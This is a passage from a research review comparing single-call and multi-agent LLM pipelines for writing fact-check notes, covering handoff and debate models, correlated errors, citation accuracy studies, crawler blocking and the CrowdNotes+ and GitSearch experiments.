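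For $N$ agents, the model assumes that their answers are independent and that the aggregator picks the correct one with probability $r$ whenever at least one agent has it. The chance of success is

$$S_{\text{multi}} = \left(r\left[1-(1-s)^N\right]\right)^d$$

(The definition as printed applies $r$ only once, but the proofs apply it at every step, as here.)

With $s = 0.95$, three agents and $r = 0.98$, a single agent succeeds 77% of the time over five steps and the group succeeds 90% of the time. Over 20 steps, the rates fall to 36% and 67%. The group's relative gain therefore rises from about 17% to 86%, and it keeps growing without limit as tasks get deeper. Greater width also increases the relative gain, because it lowers $s$ and makes spare attempts more valuable, but this effect levels off.

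The result depends heavily on the aggregator. If $r$ is 0.94 in the same example, the group is slightly worse than the single agent at each step. This disadvantage compounds as the advantage did, so the group succeeds 73% of the time over five steps. The model also doesn't account for the group using $N$ times as much computing as the single agent.

Tang and colleagues tested the prediction with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 900 mathematics problems and 2,500 short writing tasks. In both sets, the debate's advantage grew with depth and width, and more with depth. In the writing tasks, the debate's texts were usually within about 5% of the single agent's in quality, and the advantage came mainly from meeting requirements, such as using every keyword on a list. A note has few such requirements, and ordinary code can enforce some of them, such as the length limit.

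Anchan and Sen (2026) point out in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that the agents in this model don't divide the work, since each attempts every step and hands nothing over. So the theorem may support writing several drafts and selecting one, but it has little bearing on a chain of agents that research, write and check.

### When long contexts cause mistakes

Tang and colleagues' model, like Tran and Kiela's basic argument, assumes that an agent reads as well at the end of a long task as at the beginning. In Anchan and Sen's model, each step becomes more error-prone as the context grows, which favours handing the task to a new agent. The drawback of each handoff is that the new agent starts from a summary.

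They measure reliability in log-loss, $-\ln(\text{probability of success})$. Because probabilities multiply along a chain, log-losses add. A small log-loss is close to the failure rate, so 0.02 means failing about 2% of the time.

Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task statement takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary for the next agent takes 300. The log-loss of a step is 0.002 plus 0.000005 for every token in the context. A handoff adds another 0.02. Anchan and Sen chose these numbers to be plausible and did not measure them.

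One agent working alone has $1{,}000 + 400t$ tokens in its context at step $t$, which gives a log-loss of $0.007 + 0.002t$, rising from 0.009 at the first step to 0.051 at the 22nd. If a new agent instead takes over after every transaction, each one has 1,700 tokens in its context (the task, the summary and one transaction), for a log-loss of 0.0105, or 0.0305 with the handoff.

From step 12 onwards, the lone agent's next step is riskier than a handoff to a new agent. By then, however, the chain has paid for many handoffs that it didn't need, and it takes a while to earn them back. Over a ledger of $L$ transactions, the chain's total advantage is

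$$(L-1)(0.001L - 0.0215)$$

This is positive once $L$ exceeds 21.5, so splitting first wins at 22 transactions, with a total log-loss of 0.650 against 0.660.

Anchan and Sen conclude that one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions. That is true only if the alternative is a new agent for every transaction, which uses more handoffs than necessary. Their formula for the best number of steps per agent gives about 4.5 here. With four transactions per agent and the same numbers, the crossover falls to eight transactions.

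| Transactions | One agent | New agent for each transaction | New agent after every four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.7% | 87.7% | 92.4% |
| 8 | 88.0% | 80.1% | 88.5% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 67.9% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.5% |

A note that takes about five steps is well short of 22 and somewhat short of eight, so with these numbers a single agent should write it. But this depends on how much text each step adds. At 800 tokens per step, one handoff after the third step would roughly break even in a five-step task, and many web pages are longer than that. EvoNote averages 12.4 turns, which is already more than eight steps.

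The other uncertain number is how quickly a model gets worse as its context fills up. If it doesn't get worse at all, handoffs only do harm and one agent does better at any length, as Tran and Kiela concluded. Anchan and Sen ran a pilot with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on arithmetic word problems preceded by irrelevant text. It got 5.5% of the answers wrong with about 100 tokens of context and 6.0% with 63,000, so its arithmetic barely got worse. But it left out the answer line that the prompt required in 25.5% of responses at 63,000 tokens, compared with none at 100. A note writer that has read dozens of pages might similarly stop following a rule from the top of its prompt, such as the ban on opinions. Repeating the rule next to the task would be a simpler remedy than adding an agent.

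They then ran a proper test on ledgers, again with gpt-oss-20b. Some transactions reversed or released earlier ones and named them only by an identifier, so an agent had to find the amount in its context or in the handoff summary. One system was a single growing conversation, while the other gave each agent five transactions and had it write a summary listing the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. Both systems worked through the same 100 ledgers at each length.

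The single agent's failure rate per step rose with context length, from 2.7% below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. From this curve and a separate measurement of the handoff penalty, Anchan and Sen calculated that splitting should start to outperform a single agent at 10 transactions. Splitting did better at all three task lengths they tried.

| Transactions | Final balance right, one agent | Final balance right, five transactions per agent |
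|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The model also predicted success rates to within nine percentage points, on a slightly different measure that leaves out percentage fees. The predicted crossover at 10 transactions remains untested because the shortest ledgers had 20, and its uncertainty range runs from 6 to 27. The estimate of how much a handoff hurts is also too imprecise to rule out zero. The model's inputs came only from runs of the single agent and of individual handoffs, but Anchan and Sen decided how to analyse them after all the runs had finished, which makes this a weaker test than a prediction fixed in advance.

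The ledger was a favourable case for splitting because the designers knew exactly what the next agent would need, so the summary could be nearly complete. The model was also small, used little reasoning and had a cap of 512 tokens per step. Stronger models presumably cope better with long contexts, so splitting would start to help only on longer tasks.

### When the copies make the same mistakes

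Tang and colleagues' gains come from agents that fail independently. If three drafts are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 0.7% of the time. Anchan and Sen model correlated errors by assuming that all the drafts share one outcome, right or wrong, with probability $\rho$ and are independent the rest of the time. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the majority of three is wrong 2.9% of the time. More drafts help a little, but the error rate never drops below $0.5 \times 5\% = 2.5\%$.

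*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar floor from a different statistical model, and that floor rises to the error rate of a single model as the correlation approaches 1. With a fixed budget, the alternative to running more copies is to let one agent think for longer. That agent also has a floor, because it makes some mistakes however long it thinks. Anchan and Sen show that with a large enough budget, the approach with the lower floor performs better.

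Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, give the variance of the share of $N$ agents that are right, when each is right with probability $p$ and any two have correlation $\rho$:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\left(1+(N-1)\rho\right)$$

$N$ answers whose errors have correlation $\rho$ carry only as much information as $N / (1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.591 between the errors of 15 small models making rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, 30 answers carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

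The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, and the vote chose it on about 86% of those. This share is Tang and colleagues' $r$, and it was too low to help a good model.

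Repeating a task and taking the most common answer works much better when the wrong answers differ from one another. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which this method raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 points. Correct solutions to such problems reach the same number, while arithmetic mistakes lead to many different ones. Errors in drafts that all rely on the same misleading page don't vary in this way.

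Using different models should help, though perhaps less than hoped. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that errors were more correlated among models from the same developer and among more accurate models, which are the ones a designer would want to combine. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups of models chosen for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the gains were often small. On MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test, they gave 9.0 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 9.9. The largest drop, 4.3 per 100, was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. That could suit a note writer, since disagreement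 between models is a reasonable ground for abstaining.

Shared mistakes weaken checkers in the same way. In the five-step chain at the start of this section, a checker that caught 80% of errors raised the success rate from 77% to 94%. Suppose that half the time, whatever caused the writer's error also keeps the checker from detecting it. The checker then catches only 40% of errors, and the chain succeeds 85% of the time. If the new attempt after a caught error also repeats the original mistake half the time, the success rate drops to 82%, so five checks add little to the original 77%.

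In Ao and colleagues' framework, a checker that is an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from rereading the same material, but can gain from a new signal, such as a test result or a page that the earlier steps did not have. For the invented note about a baby born alive, AAP's article would be such a page. Real models aren't ideal, so a checker with a fresh context may still notice something the writer missed in the same evidence. Anchan and Sen consider this plausible but untested.

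## Retrieval and citation steps and the tests of them

A checker helps most when it can read a page that the earlier steps did not have, so a pipeline's accuracy depends heavily on which pages it finds. Wu and colleagues describe the retrieval and citation steps of their health-note system, CrowdNotes+, in enough detail to follow one post through them. The post claims that Anthony Fauci, long the US government's best-known adviser on infectious diseases, now "admits" that COVID vaccines cause myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle), and asks whether he should be prosecuted for lying.

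### From a post to a few passages

The model begins by writing several search queries with different aims. For this post, it wrote one to find Fauci's own statement, one to find a report by the CDC, the US public health agency, on adolescent boys, and one to find research comparing the risk after infection with the risk after vaccination. A single query in the post's words would probably return mostly pages about the accusation and miss the research.

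A program runs each query through Google, pools the results and removes duplicates. The pool for this post included two CDC pages, an article in the medical journal JAMA, an American Heart Association news release, a FactCheck.org article, and a public-health group's alert about this rumour.

The model then sees the post and each result's title, short summary and address, and must answer with only the number of the most useful result. The program removes that result from the pool and prompts the model again until it has enough results. The prompt describes a useful result as one that is on topic, likely to add background and reliable enough to be worth opening. The model has not yet read any of the pages, so it judges reliability from an address and a line or two of text. Here the program stopped after two results, the alert and the FactCheck.org article, because Wu and colleagues limited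 the model to the number of links in the human note on the same post.

In the next step, passage matching, a program downloads the selected pages, removes menus and reference lists, and cuts the text into passages of 512 tokens. Each passage repeats the last 128 tokens of the one before, so a sentence cut off in one passage usually appears whole in a neighbouring one. An embedding model then turns the post and every passage into lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. The pipeline sends the passage closest to the post from each page to the writing call.

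A passage can resemble the post without answering it. The FactCheck.org passage concerns a different Fauci remark, from March 2020, about safety testing of future vaccines. The finished note ends with the claim that myocarditis is more frequent after infection than after vaccination, but neither passage contains that comparison in the parts that Wu and colleagues print. An American Heart Association page in the pool has the comparison in its URL, but the two-link limit excluded it. The note still passed all of Wu and colleagues' quality tests.

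Wu and colleagues tested two of the steps, the varied queries and the rounds of selection, by removing them. With o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, 81% of finished notes passed every test when both steps were kept, 74% without the varied queries, and 72% without the rounds of selection. With MedGemma-27B, the corresponding figures were 69%, 65% and 58%.

CrowdNotes+ does not test whether its evidence is sufficient before it writes a note. Such a test would look for a passage that answers each question the post raises. An unanswered question would trigger a new query or, once the budget runs out, abstention. Li and Bakker's pipeline comes closer, since its triage call can abstain for lack of evidence, and *GitSearch* starts from the gaps and searches to fill them. The closest check in CrowdNotes+ is a relevance test, which the evidence passes if at least one passage adds useful background.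 This test is much easier to pass, and Wu and colleagues apply it only when they score the results, so it does not affect the writing. The evidence that o3 selected failed it on about 4% of posts in one half of their benchmark and 8% in the other, and the pipeline still wrote notes on those posts.

Searching more to make up for thin evidence can backfire. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) studied research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They tested seven different caps on the number of tool calls and had a model judge whether each cited page supported the text that cited it.

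| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: citations supported | Claude Opus 4.6: citations supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The links hardly changed, and at every level more than 92% of them opened and were on the right topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, but part of it may come from their scoring, which applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, so a long report with sparse citations would do worse. Few notes need 150 tool calls, but more than half of GPT-5.4's total drop came between two and ten calls, a range that matters for notes. A further search for one named gap seems safer than a general instruction to research more.

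### Three ways to attach a link

The model can write and cite in a single pass, putting a link, or a number that stands for one, beside each sentence. According to *C²-Cite* (2026), the method's weak point is that it relies on the model to follow the requested format precisely.

The alternative is to write the text without links and attach sources afterwards. A second step can search for a page that supports each finished sentence. Some methods instead use the model's internal signals to trace which source a sentence drew on. Both approaches require extra computation. Searching for support also risks attaching a source to a wrong sentence, because the search is for a page that supports what was already written.

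A pipeline can also allow only links that are already in its evidence file, at whatever stage it adds citations. In CrowdNotes+, a strict version, the prompt forbids web addresses in the note and a program adds the addresses of the selected pages at the end, so the model cannot invent or misspell one. But the program adds every selected page whether or not the note uses it, which is how the FactCheck.org article ended up under the Fauci note. In a looser version, the model cites passages by number, and a program replaces each number with the passage's address and rejects any number that is not in the file.

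Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with citing afterwards. They ran four methods of each kind on four datasets, nearly all with one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Correctness in the table combines how many of the method's citations are in a reference list with how much of that list the method found. Coverage is the share of the reference citations that appear in the answer.

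| Dataset | While writing: correctness | While writing: coverage | Afterwards: correctness | Afterwards: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 21% | 37% | 42% | 75% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 12% | 65% | 12% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 27% | 97% | 26% | 99% |
| FEVER (checking single claims) | 94% | 27% | 75% | 74% |

Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes work and citing while writing where precision matters most. FEVER is the closest of the four to note writing, and there citing while writing was more correct but found far fewer of the reference sources. That suits a note, which needs one or two good links. It is hard to put much weight on this result, though, because the paper defines coverage in almost the same words as the recall that goes into correctness, and it's unclear how one method can score 94% on one and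 27% on the other. The more advanced methods also differed in more than timing, since the one that cited afterwards searched again and verified its citations.

Two reviewers from a university library read a sample of the answers. Every claim had adequate support in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations written with the text. Between 37% and 41% of the answers contained a citation that was invented or outside the reference collection. A closed list of links mostly prevents this. Access to retrieved documents made a bigger difference than timing. On FEVER, it raised correctness from 27% to 77% when citations were written with the text. For a note pipeline, getting the right passages into the prompt probably matters more than when the link is added.

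### Does the link open, and does the page support the sentence?

Checking whether cited links open catches real errors. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten search-equipped models and research agents. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not open. The researchers looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, 3% to 13% of each model's cited addresses had probably never existed. For four of the OpenAI models, the archive had no copy of any of the dead links.

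Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another breakdown in the paper puts probably invented links at 1.8% for GPT-5.1 after correction, so the true remainder may be a little higher. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead. A pipeline can avoid this problem by having ordinary code block answers that contain flagged links. The live pages that replaced dead links may not support the models' sentences, which the study did not test.

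A link checker can also be too strict. Many servers refuse automated requests with error 403, but when Rao and colleagues opened such pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live. In one of their datasets, 7% to 17% of all addresses returned this error, and most of these belonged to academic publishers. A checker that treats them as dead would wrongly reject journal articles more often than blogs.

A model judge's verdicts on support are usually summarised as citation recall, the share of statements that their cited passages support, and citation precision, the share of citations that contribute support. The table shows an invented note with three statements and four citations.

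| Statement | Links | Does a linked page support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Senomyx put no fetal cells into food. | The Columbian | Yes |
| Its research used lab-grown cells in place of human taste receptors. | AAP, and a food regulator's page on foodborne illness | Yes, AAP does |
| The cells come from a line that dates from the early 1970s. | An address that does not open | No |

Two of the three statements have support, so recall is 67%. Two of the four links contribute, so precision is 50%. The third statement is true, and The Columbian would support it, but the note doesn't cite The Columbian there. If it did, and dropped the two useless links, both numbers would be 100%.

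Suppose the note puts all four links at the end, as CrowdNotes+ does. Each statement can then draw on any of them, and recall rises to 3/3 although the writer has improved nothing. Precision stays at 50%. A pipeline can raise recall by adding links, so recall is informative only alongside precision. Neither number measures truth. For example, the first section's note about a baby born alive would score 100% on both. Some researchers use the words differently. Saxena and colleagues' recall and precision count matches with a reference list, whether or not the source supports the sentence.

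### CrowdNotes+ against human notes

Wu and colleagues used CrowdNotes+ to compare augmentation, in which the model writes a note from links that a human contributor supplied, with automation, in which the model finds and ranks its own links by the steps above. If a single call writes all the queries, automation takes about four model calls per note: that call, one for each selected link (human notes in the benchmark have 1.8 on average) and one to write the note.

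The HealthNotes benchmark has 1,268 human-written notes on health posts, half rated Helpful on X and half rated Not Helpful. Fifteen models wrote notes on the same posts. In the automation setting, the models could see only pages already online when the human wrote the original note.

Each note then had to pass the relevance, correctness and helpfulness gates from the first section, in that order. These gates are meant to stop a well-written note from scoring on style alone. The table shows the share of notes that passed all three, for human writers and four of the models.

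| Writer | Posts with a Helpful human note: people's links | Same posts: model's own links | Posts with a Not Helpful human note: people's links | Same posts: model's own links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | – | 6% | – |
| o3 | 87% | 92% | 41% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 88% | 40% | 70% |
| MedGemma-27B | 79% | 80% | 31% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 49% | 18% | 36% |

Strong models outperformed people when both used the same links, and did better still with links they chose themselves. Choosing their own links helped most on posts where the human note had failed, partly because 29% of those notes had no relevant evidence. The small model Llama-3.1-8B did worse than people on posts that already had a Helpful note, and even worse with links it chose itself.

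Over the whole benchmark, o3 with its own links scored 81% and people scored 39%. Much of that 42-point gap comes from how Wu and colleagues built the benchmark. They chose half the human notes because raters had rejected them, then judged helpfulness with a model trained on raters' verdicts, so people were bound to score near zero on that half. Among all the health notes with a settled status, 80% were Helpful. With that mix, o3 would still lead clearly, scoring about 88% compared with about 60% for people.

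The correctness gate may favour the models too. The judge compares each note with one passage from each page, and the models wrote from those same passages. A person's note that relied on another paragraph of the page could fail for a statement that the page fully supports.

Wu and colleagues also asked three annotators to choose between unlabeled human and model notes on 100 posts. The annotators preferred o3's note 87% of the time, GPT-4.1's 77% and MedGemma-27B's 62%. Here, too, raters had rejected half the human notes.

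In a separate comparison of the evidence alone, GPT-4.1 with web access judged o3's sources more useful than the human contributors' on 66% of posts and less useful on 22%. In one case where o3 did worse, the post praised Kenya's new health insurance fund. The human contributor had linked to reporting on delays in registering patients and processing claims, while o3 chose a general overview of the law that created the fund. In another, the post misrepresented a study of excess deaths, and the human linked to the study itself while o3 linked to a press release about it. The prompt for selecting sources contains only titles and one-line summaries, and both of o3's choices look reasonable on that information.

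The finding that Wu and colleagues stress most is that 11% of the notes that raters on X had found Helpful failed the relevance gate, and another 14% failed on correctness. Two experts reviewed the 89 notes that failed on correctness and attributed the failures to missing support in the source, a misreading of the source, or a conclusion broader than the source allows. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters mistake fluent style for accuracy. The experts' review suggests that many of these errors are real, but nobody measured fluency. Raters may not open the links, or may know from elsewhere that a note is true. Whatever the reason, a Helpful rating is weak evidence that the cited page supports the note.

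The study compares CrowdNotes+ only with people and with versions of itself that have one part missing. It did not test a model that received the post and a search tool and wrote a note in one call. The results are good evidence that a capable model with well-chosen sources can write better health notes than the average volunteer, but they don't show that splitting the job into steps is the reason.

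### How often cited pages fail to support the text

Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, are probably the best available comparison for notes, because they are short and rely on retrieved pages. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of claims, and another 7.0% were missing from the text that the study's program could retrieve, so the program may have missed the support for some of them. If the claims in a note failed independently and at the same rate, about 70% of three-claim notes would be fully supported.

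They also found that a source's quality was largely unrelated to how well it supported the claim. A pipeline that uses only reputable outlets will therefore still need to check that each source supports its claim.

Longer reports do much worse. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the text only 39% to 77% of the time. For the weakest open model, that last figure was 24%. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, compared with 77% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search engines and research agents, reports citation accuracy between 40% and 80%, and found that 97.5% of the statements from Perplexity's research agent lacked support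 in the agent's own sources. These scores are so far apart that the choice of judge and the definition of a statement must account for some of the difference.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three open systems in which several agents search, summarise and write, and traced each unsupported sentence to the agent that introduced the fault. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model throughout. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it. In MS-Agent, some citations in the final report pointed to the system's internal notes because the system had lost the original addresses.

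Agents that condensed one document at a time made few mistakes. AI-Q's extracts from single pages were faulty 3.8% of the time, whereas its summaries of all the results for a query had faults in 62.0% of sentences. The orchestrator made fewer mistakes than most other agents, but it introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. Most of these were citation errors, such as using a fact that came without a source or dropping a needed link.

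These findings led Hirsch and colleagues to try two repairs separately on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the original extracts in place of another agent's summaries, and the other added a sentence to its prompt forbidding uncited information. Recall rose from about 65% to 70% with either change, but the standard errors were about four points, so the increase could be due to chance. Precision rose from 88% to 94% with the extracts and to 91% with the new instruction. The judge model behind these figures matched human labels on 76% of the 50 sentences they checked, so small differences should be treated with caution. Still, the writing call in a note pipeline should receive the passages themselves, each with its address, rather than a summary of several pages, because this change is easy to make.

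### Sites that AI crawlers cannot read

All of these steps depend on the pipeline reaching the best page, and often it can't. Many sites use a robots.txt file to ask particular crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to stay away. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

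The problem for note writers is smaller than that gap suggests. Many of the bans apply to crawlers that collect training data, and a search tool might not use those crawlers. Compliance with the file is also voluntary. Some sites also block AI crawlers at the server, but the two groups differed less in this, with about a quarter of each blocking Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, studied only bans on the crawlers that AI tools use for search. They followed 8,082 news and media sites from 2022 to 2025 and found that the sites that banned these crawlers were mostly large, factually reliable, and centrist or left of centre. The pool of sites still open to ChatGPT and Perplexity therefore became less factual and moved to the right, while Gemini's pool hardly changed in either respect. Sites that barred Perplexity's crawler lost nearly half their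 visits from Perplexity, mainly to other large outlets.

AI tools partly make up for this by choosing more factual sites. On a scale from 0 (most factual) to 10 (least factual), the sites they sent readers to averaged 1.7 to 2.2, compared with 2.5 for ordinary search. They sent a larger share of readers to academic journals and a smaller share to newspapers. The loss may hurt a note writer more than these averages suggest, because a note often needs the one newspaper that reported an event. *AI chatbots answers cite narrow range of top newsbrands*, in Press Gazette, reports a study in which the BBC did not appear at all in answers from ChatGPT or Gemini.

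Google's search is largely an exception. Blocking Google's AI-training crawler does not keep a site out of AI Overviews, and until 2026 a site could leave them only by giving up search traffic. On 31 August 2026, Google made a setting available to all sites that removes them from AI Overviews without affecting their search ranking. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, found that almost no sites used it. A week later, overviews were still citing more than 99.5% of 14,871 sites that block AI crawlers, and by mid-November the share of sites without citations had not risen. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, had published a forecast that up to 30% of the world's top sites would vanish from the overviews after 15 September, when the web-services company Cloudflare planned to start blocking AI crawlers by default on pages with advertising. Liu's data show no drop of that size. A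 pipeline that searches through Google may therefore find good sources that one relying on Perplexity misses.

After finding a page in the search results, the program has to download its text, once for the writer and again for the checker. If a newspaper's server blocks the download, a cautious checker rejects the newspaper and accepts a freely accessible blog that makes the same point. If the checker recorded "could not read" separately from "does not support", the pipeline could at least look for another reputable page before falling back on the blog.

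Blocked reporting also reaches AI tools by other routes. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found in a Canadian audit that models readily covered paywalled stories, usually by finding a free version at another outlet. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* describes tools that cited syndicated or copied versions of articles, and several that seemed to ignore crawler bans. A copy may support a note's statements as well as the original does, but a credibility check that looks up the publisher will grade the site that hosts the copy, not the newsroom that did the reporting.

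## Offline experiments on note pipelines and single calls

CrowdNotes+ did better than volunteers, but Wu and colleagues did not compare it with a single call to a model that could search. *GitSearch* includes that comparison, so it is the most direct offline test of whether splitting the job helps. "Offline" means that the researchers ran each system on old posts and scored the notes themselves, without showing them to raters on X.

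### GitSearch: listing the gaps before searching

Singh, Jaidka and Kan gathered 78,698 English-language posts about US politics, each with at least one Community Note. They tested on 488 recent posts, dated from May to early September 2025, that had a note rated Helpful. They had already removed posts whose notes depended on an image or video, so the test is text-only.

The pipeline makes three calls, and the control makes one.

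```
gaps    = list_gaps(post, existing_notes)                # call 1
article = search_and_write(post, existing_notes, gaps)   # call 2, can search
note    = write_note(post, article)                      # call 3, cannot search

control = search_and_write_note(post)                    # 1 call, can search
```

The gap call looks for six kinds of problem: claims with no source, contradictions, vague references, missing context, sources that need checking, and parts of the post that nobody has addressed. For each problem, it writes a short description, a priority from 1 to 5 and a search query. The existing notes are volunteers' proposals that still have the status Needs More Ratings. If there are none, the model is prompted to treat every factual claim in the post as a gap.

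The search call uses this list to write a short fact-checking article with links. The writing call then condenses the article into a note, and its prompt forbids adding information that isn't in the article.

The control uses the same model and the same prompt rules on length, neutrality and sources. The search budgets are equal only in that each system gets one call that can search. The model decides how many searches to run inside that call, and a list of ready-made queries may well lead it to run more. The pipeline also makes two further calls to read and write.

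### What the evaluators found

Singh and colleagues drew 100 posts at random and collected four notes on each. One was the Rated Helpful human note. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the other three, one with GitSearch, one with the single call, and one with a simplified Supernotes that merged the existing notes without any search or simulated jury. Two evaluators with research experience and a working knowledge of US politics each took 50 posts, answered questions about every note and ranked the four notes on each post.

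No post had two evaluators, so agreement between evaluators can't be measured. Singh and colleagues also don't say whether the evaluators knew which system wrote each note. Wu and colleagues hid who wrote each note and shuffled the order in their preference test.

| Evaluators' answer | Single call | GitSearch | Merged notes | Human note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information is correct | 96% | 99% | 96% | 94% |
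| Sources exist | 80% | 89% | 83% | 91% |
| Sources directly support the note | 89% | 91% | 73% | 87% |
| Sources are credible | 88% | 90% | 77% | 81% |
| Facts are relevant to the post | 85% | 97% | 91% | 93% |
| Note has all necessary context | 65% | 87% | 53% | 69% |
| Helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.87 | 3.14 | 3.36 |

The evaluators preferred GitSearch's note to the single call's on 59% of posts, and to the human note on 69%.

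Most of the gain over the single call is in context and relevance, where gaps of 22 and 12 points on 100 posts are unlikely to be due to chance. The single call was already accurate 96% of the time by this measure, which left little room for improvement. The increase to 99% is a difference of three notes, which chance could easily produce, and Singh and colleagues don't test it for significance. The 59% preference is also uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 49% to 69%.

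For the single call, 80% of notes had sources that existed, yet 89% had sources that directly supported the text. Presumably the evaluators gave credit when one link was dead but another supported the note.

GitSearch still had missing sources in 11% of its notes, although its writing call should use only links from the article. That rule can't prevent this when the article itself contains a made-up link. One sample article in Singh and colleagues' paper lists a YouTube video with the identifier "FortDodgeRally2015", which has 18 characters instead of the 11 in real YouTube identifiers. The writing call chose two other links, so the made-up one did not appear in the final note. A program that kept its own list of the pages the search returned would have caught the made-up link.

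### Did the steps help, or the extra notes?

GitSearch's first two prompts include the existing notes, while the single call received only the post. All 100 posts in the human evaluation probably had existing notes, because the merged version can't run without them.

One post said only "FIRED." in reply to someone who wanted Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, to resign. The single call answered that the post lacked context, and the evaluator gave it 1 out of 5. GitSearch wrote that Powell had not been fired and scored 4. But one of the existing notes named Powell and another linked to a CNN article about him, so GitSearch had the information that the single call lacked. A single call with the same notes in its prompt might have done as well. Ao and colleagues warn about comparisons like this, in which two systems differ in their evidence as well as in how they divide the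 work.

Singh and colleagues try to measure the value of the existing notes with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. A model judge gave GitSearch's notes 3.22 out of 5 for helpfulness with the existing notes and 2.99 without them. However, the two scores seem to come from different groups of posts rather than from the same posts run twice. GitSearch produced 484 notes, and 265 of the test posts had existing notes, which leaves 219. Averaging the two sets of scores with those weights reproduces GitSearch's overall scores on all five of the judge's measures to within 0.001. If the groups were different, posts that had attracted several notes may simply have been easier to write about.

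GitSearch probably keeps part of its lead over the single call when it has no volunteers' work to draw on. It scored 2.99 for helpfulness on the posts without notes, while the single call averaged 2.77 over all posts. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the paper doesn't report the single call's score on just the posts without notes.

GPT-5.2 scored every note in the test set against the Rated Helpful human note. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, GitSearch beat the single call by 0.43 points on finding the post's main claim, 0.36 on completeness, 0.34 on helpfulness and 0.22 on agreement with the facts in the human note. With GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, the gains on the main claim and completeness were similar, but the gain in helpfulness fell to 0.16, which was not statistically significant. The notes also had more technical faults, such as broken links or cut-off text.

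The judge gave the merged notes and GitSearch's notes nearly the same helpfulness scores (3.13 and 3.11), but the evaluators preferred GitSearch's note to the merged one on 81% of posts.

Formatting can also lower the helpfulness score of a single call. Grok-4 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research each wrote notes in one call and scored only 1.80 and 1.99 for helpfulness, although they found the main claim about as well as the other single calls. Their scores were probably low because of long source lists, which a few lines of code could have trimmed. A program added every source they returned to the end of the note, about 22 links per note for Grok-4 and 19 for Sonar.

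### Old posts and new evidence

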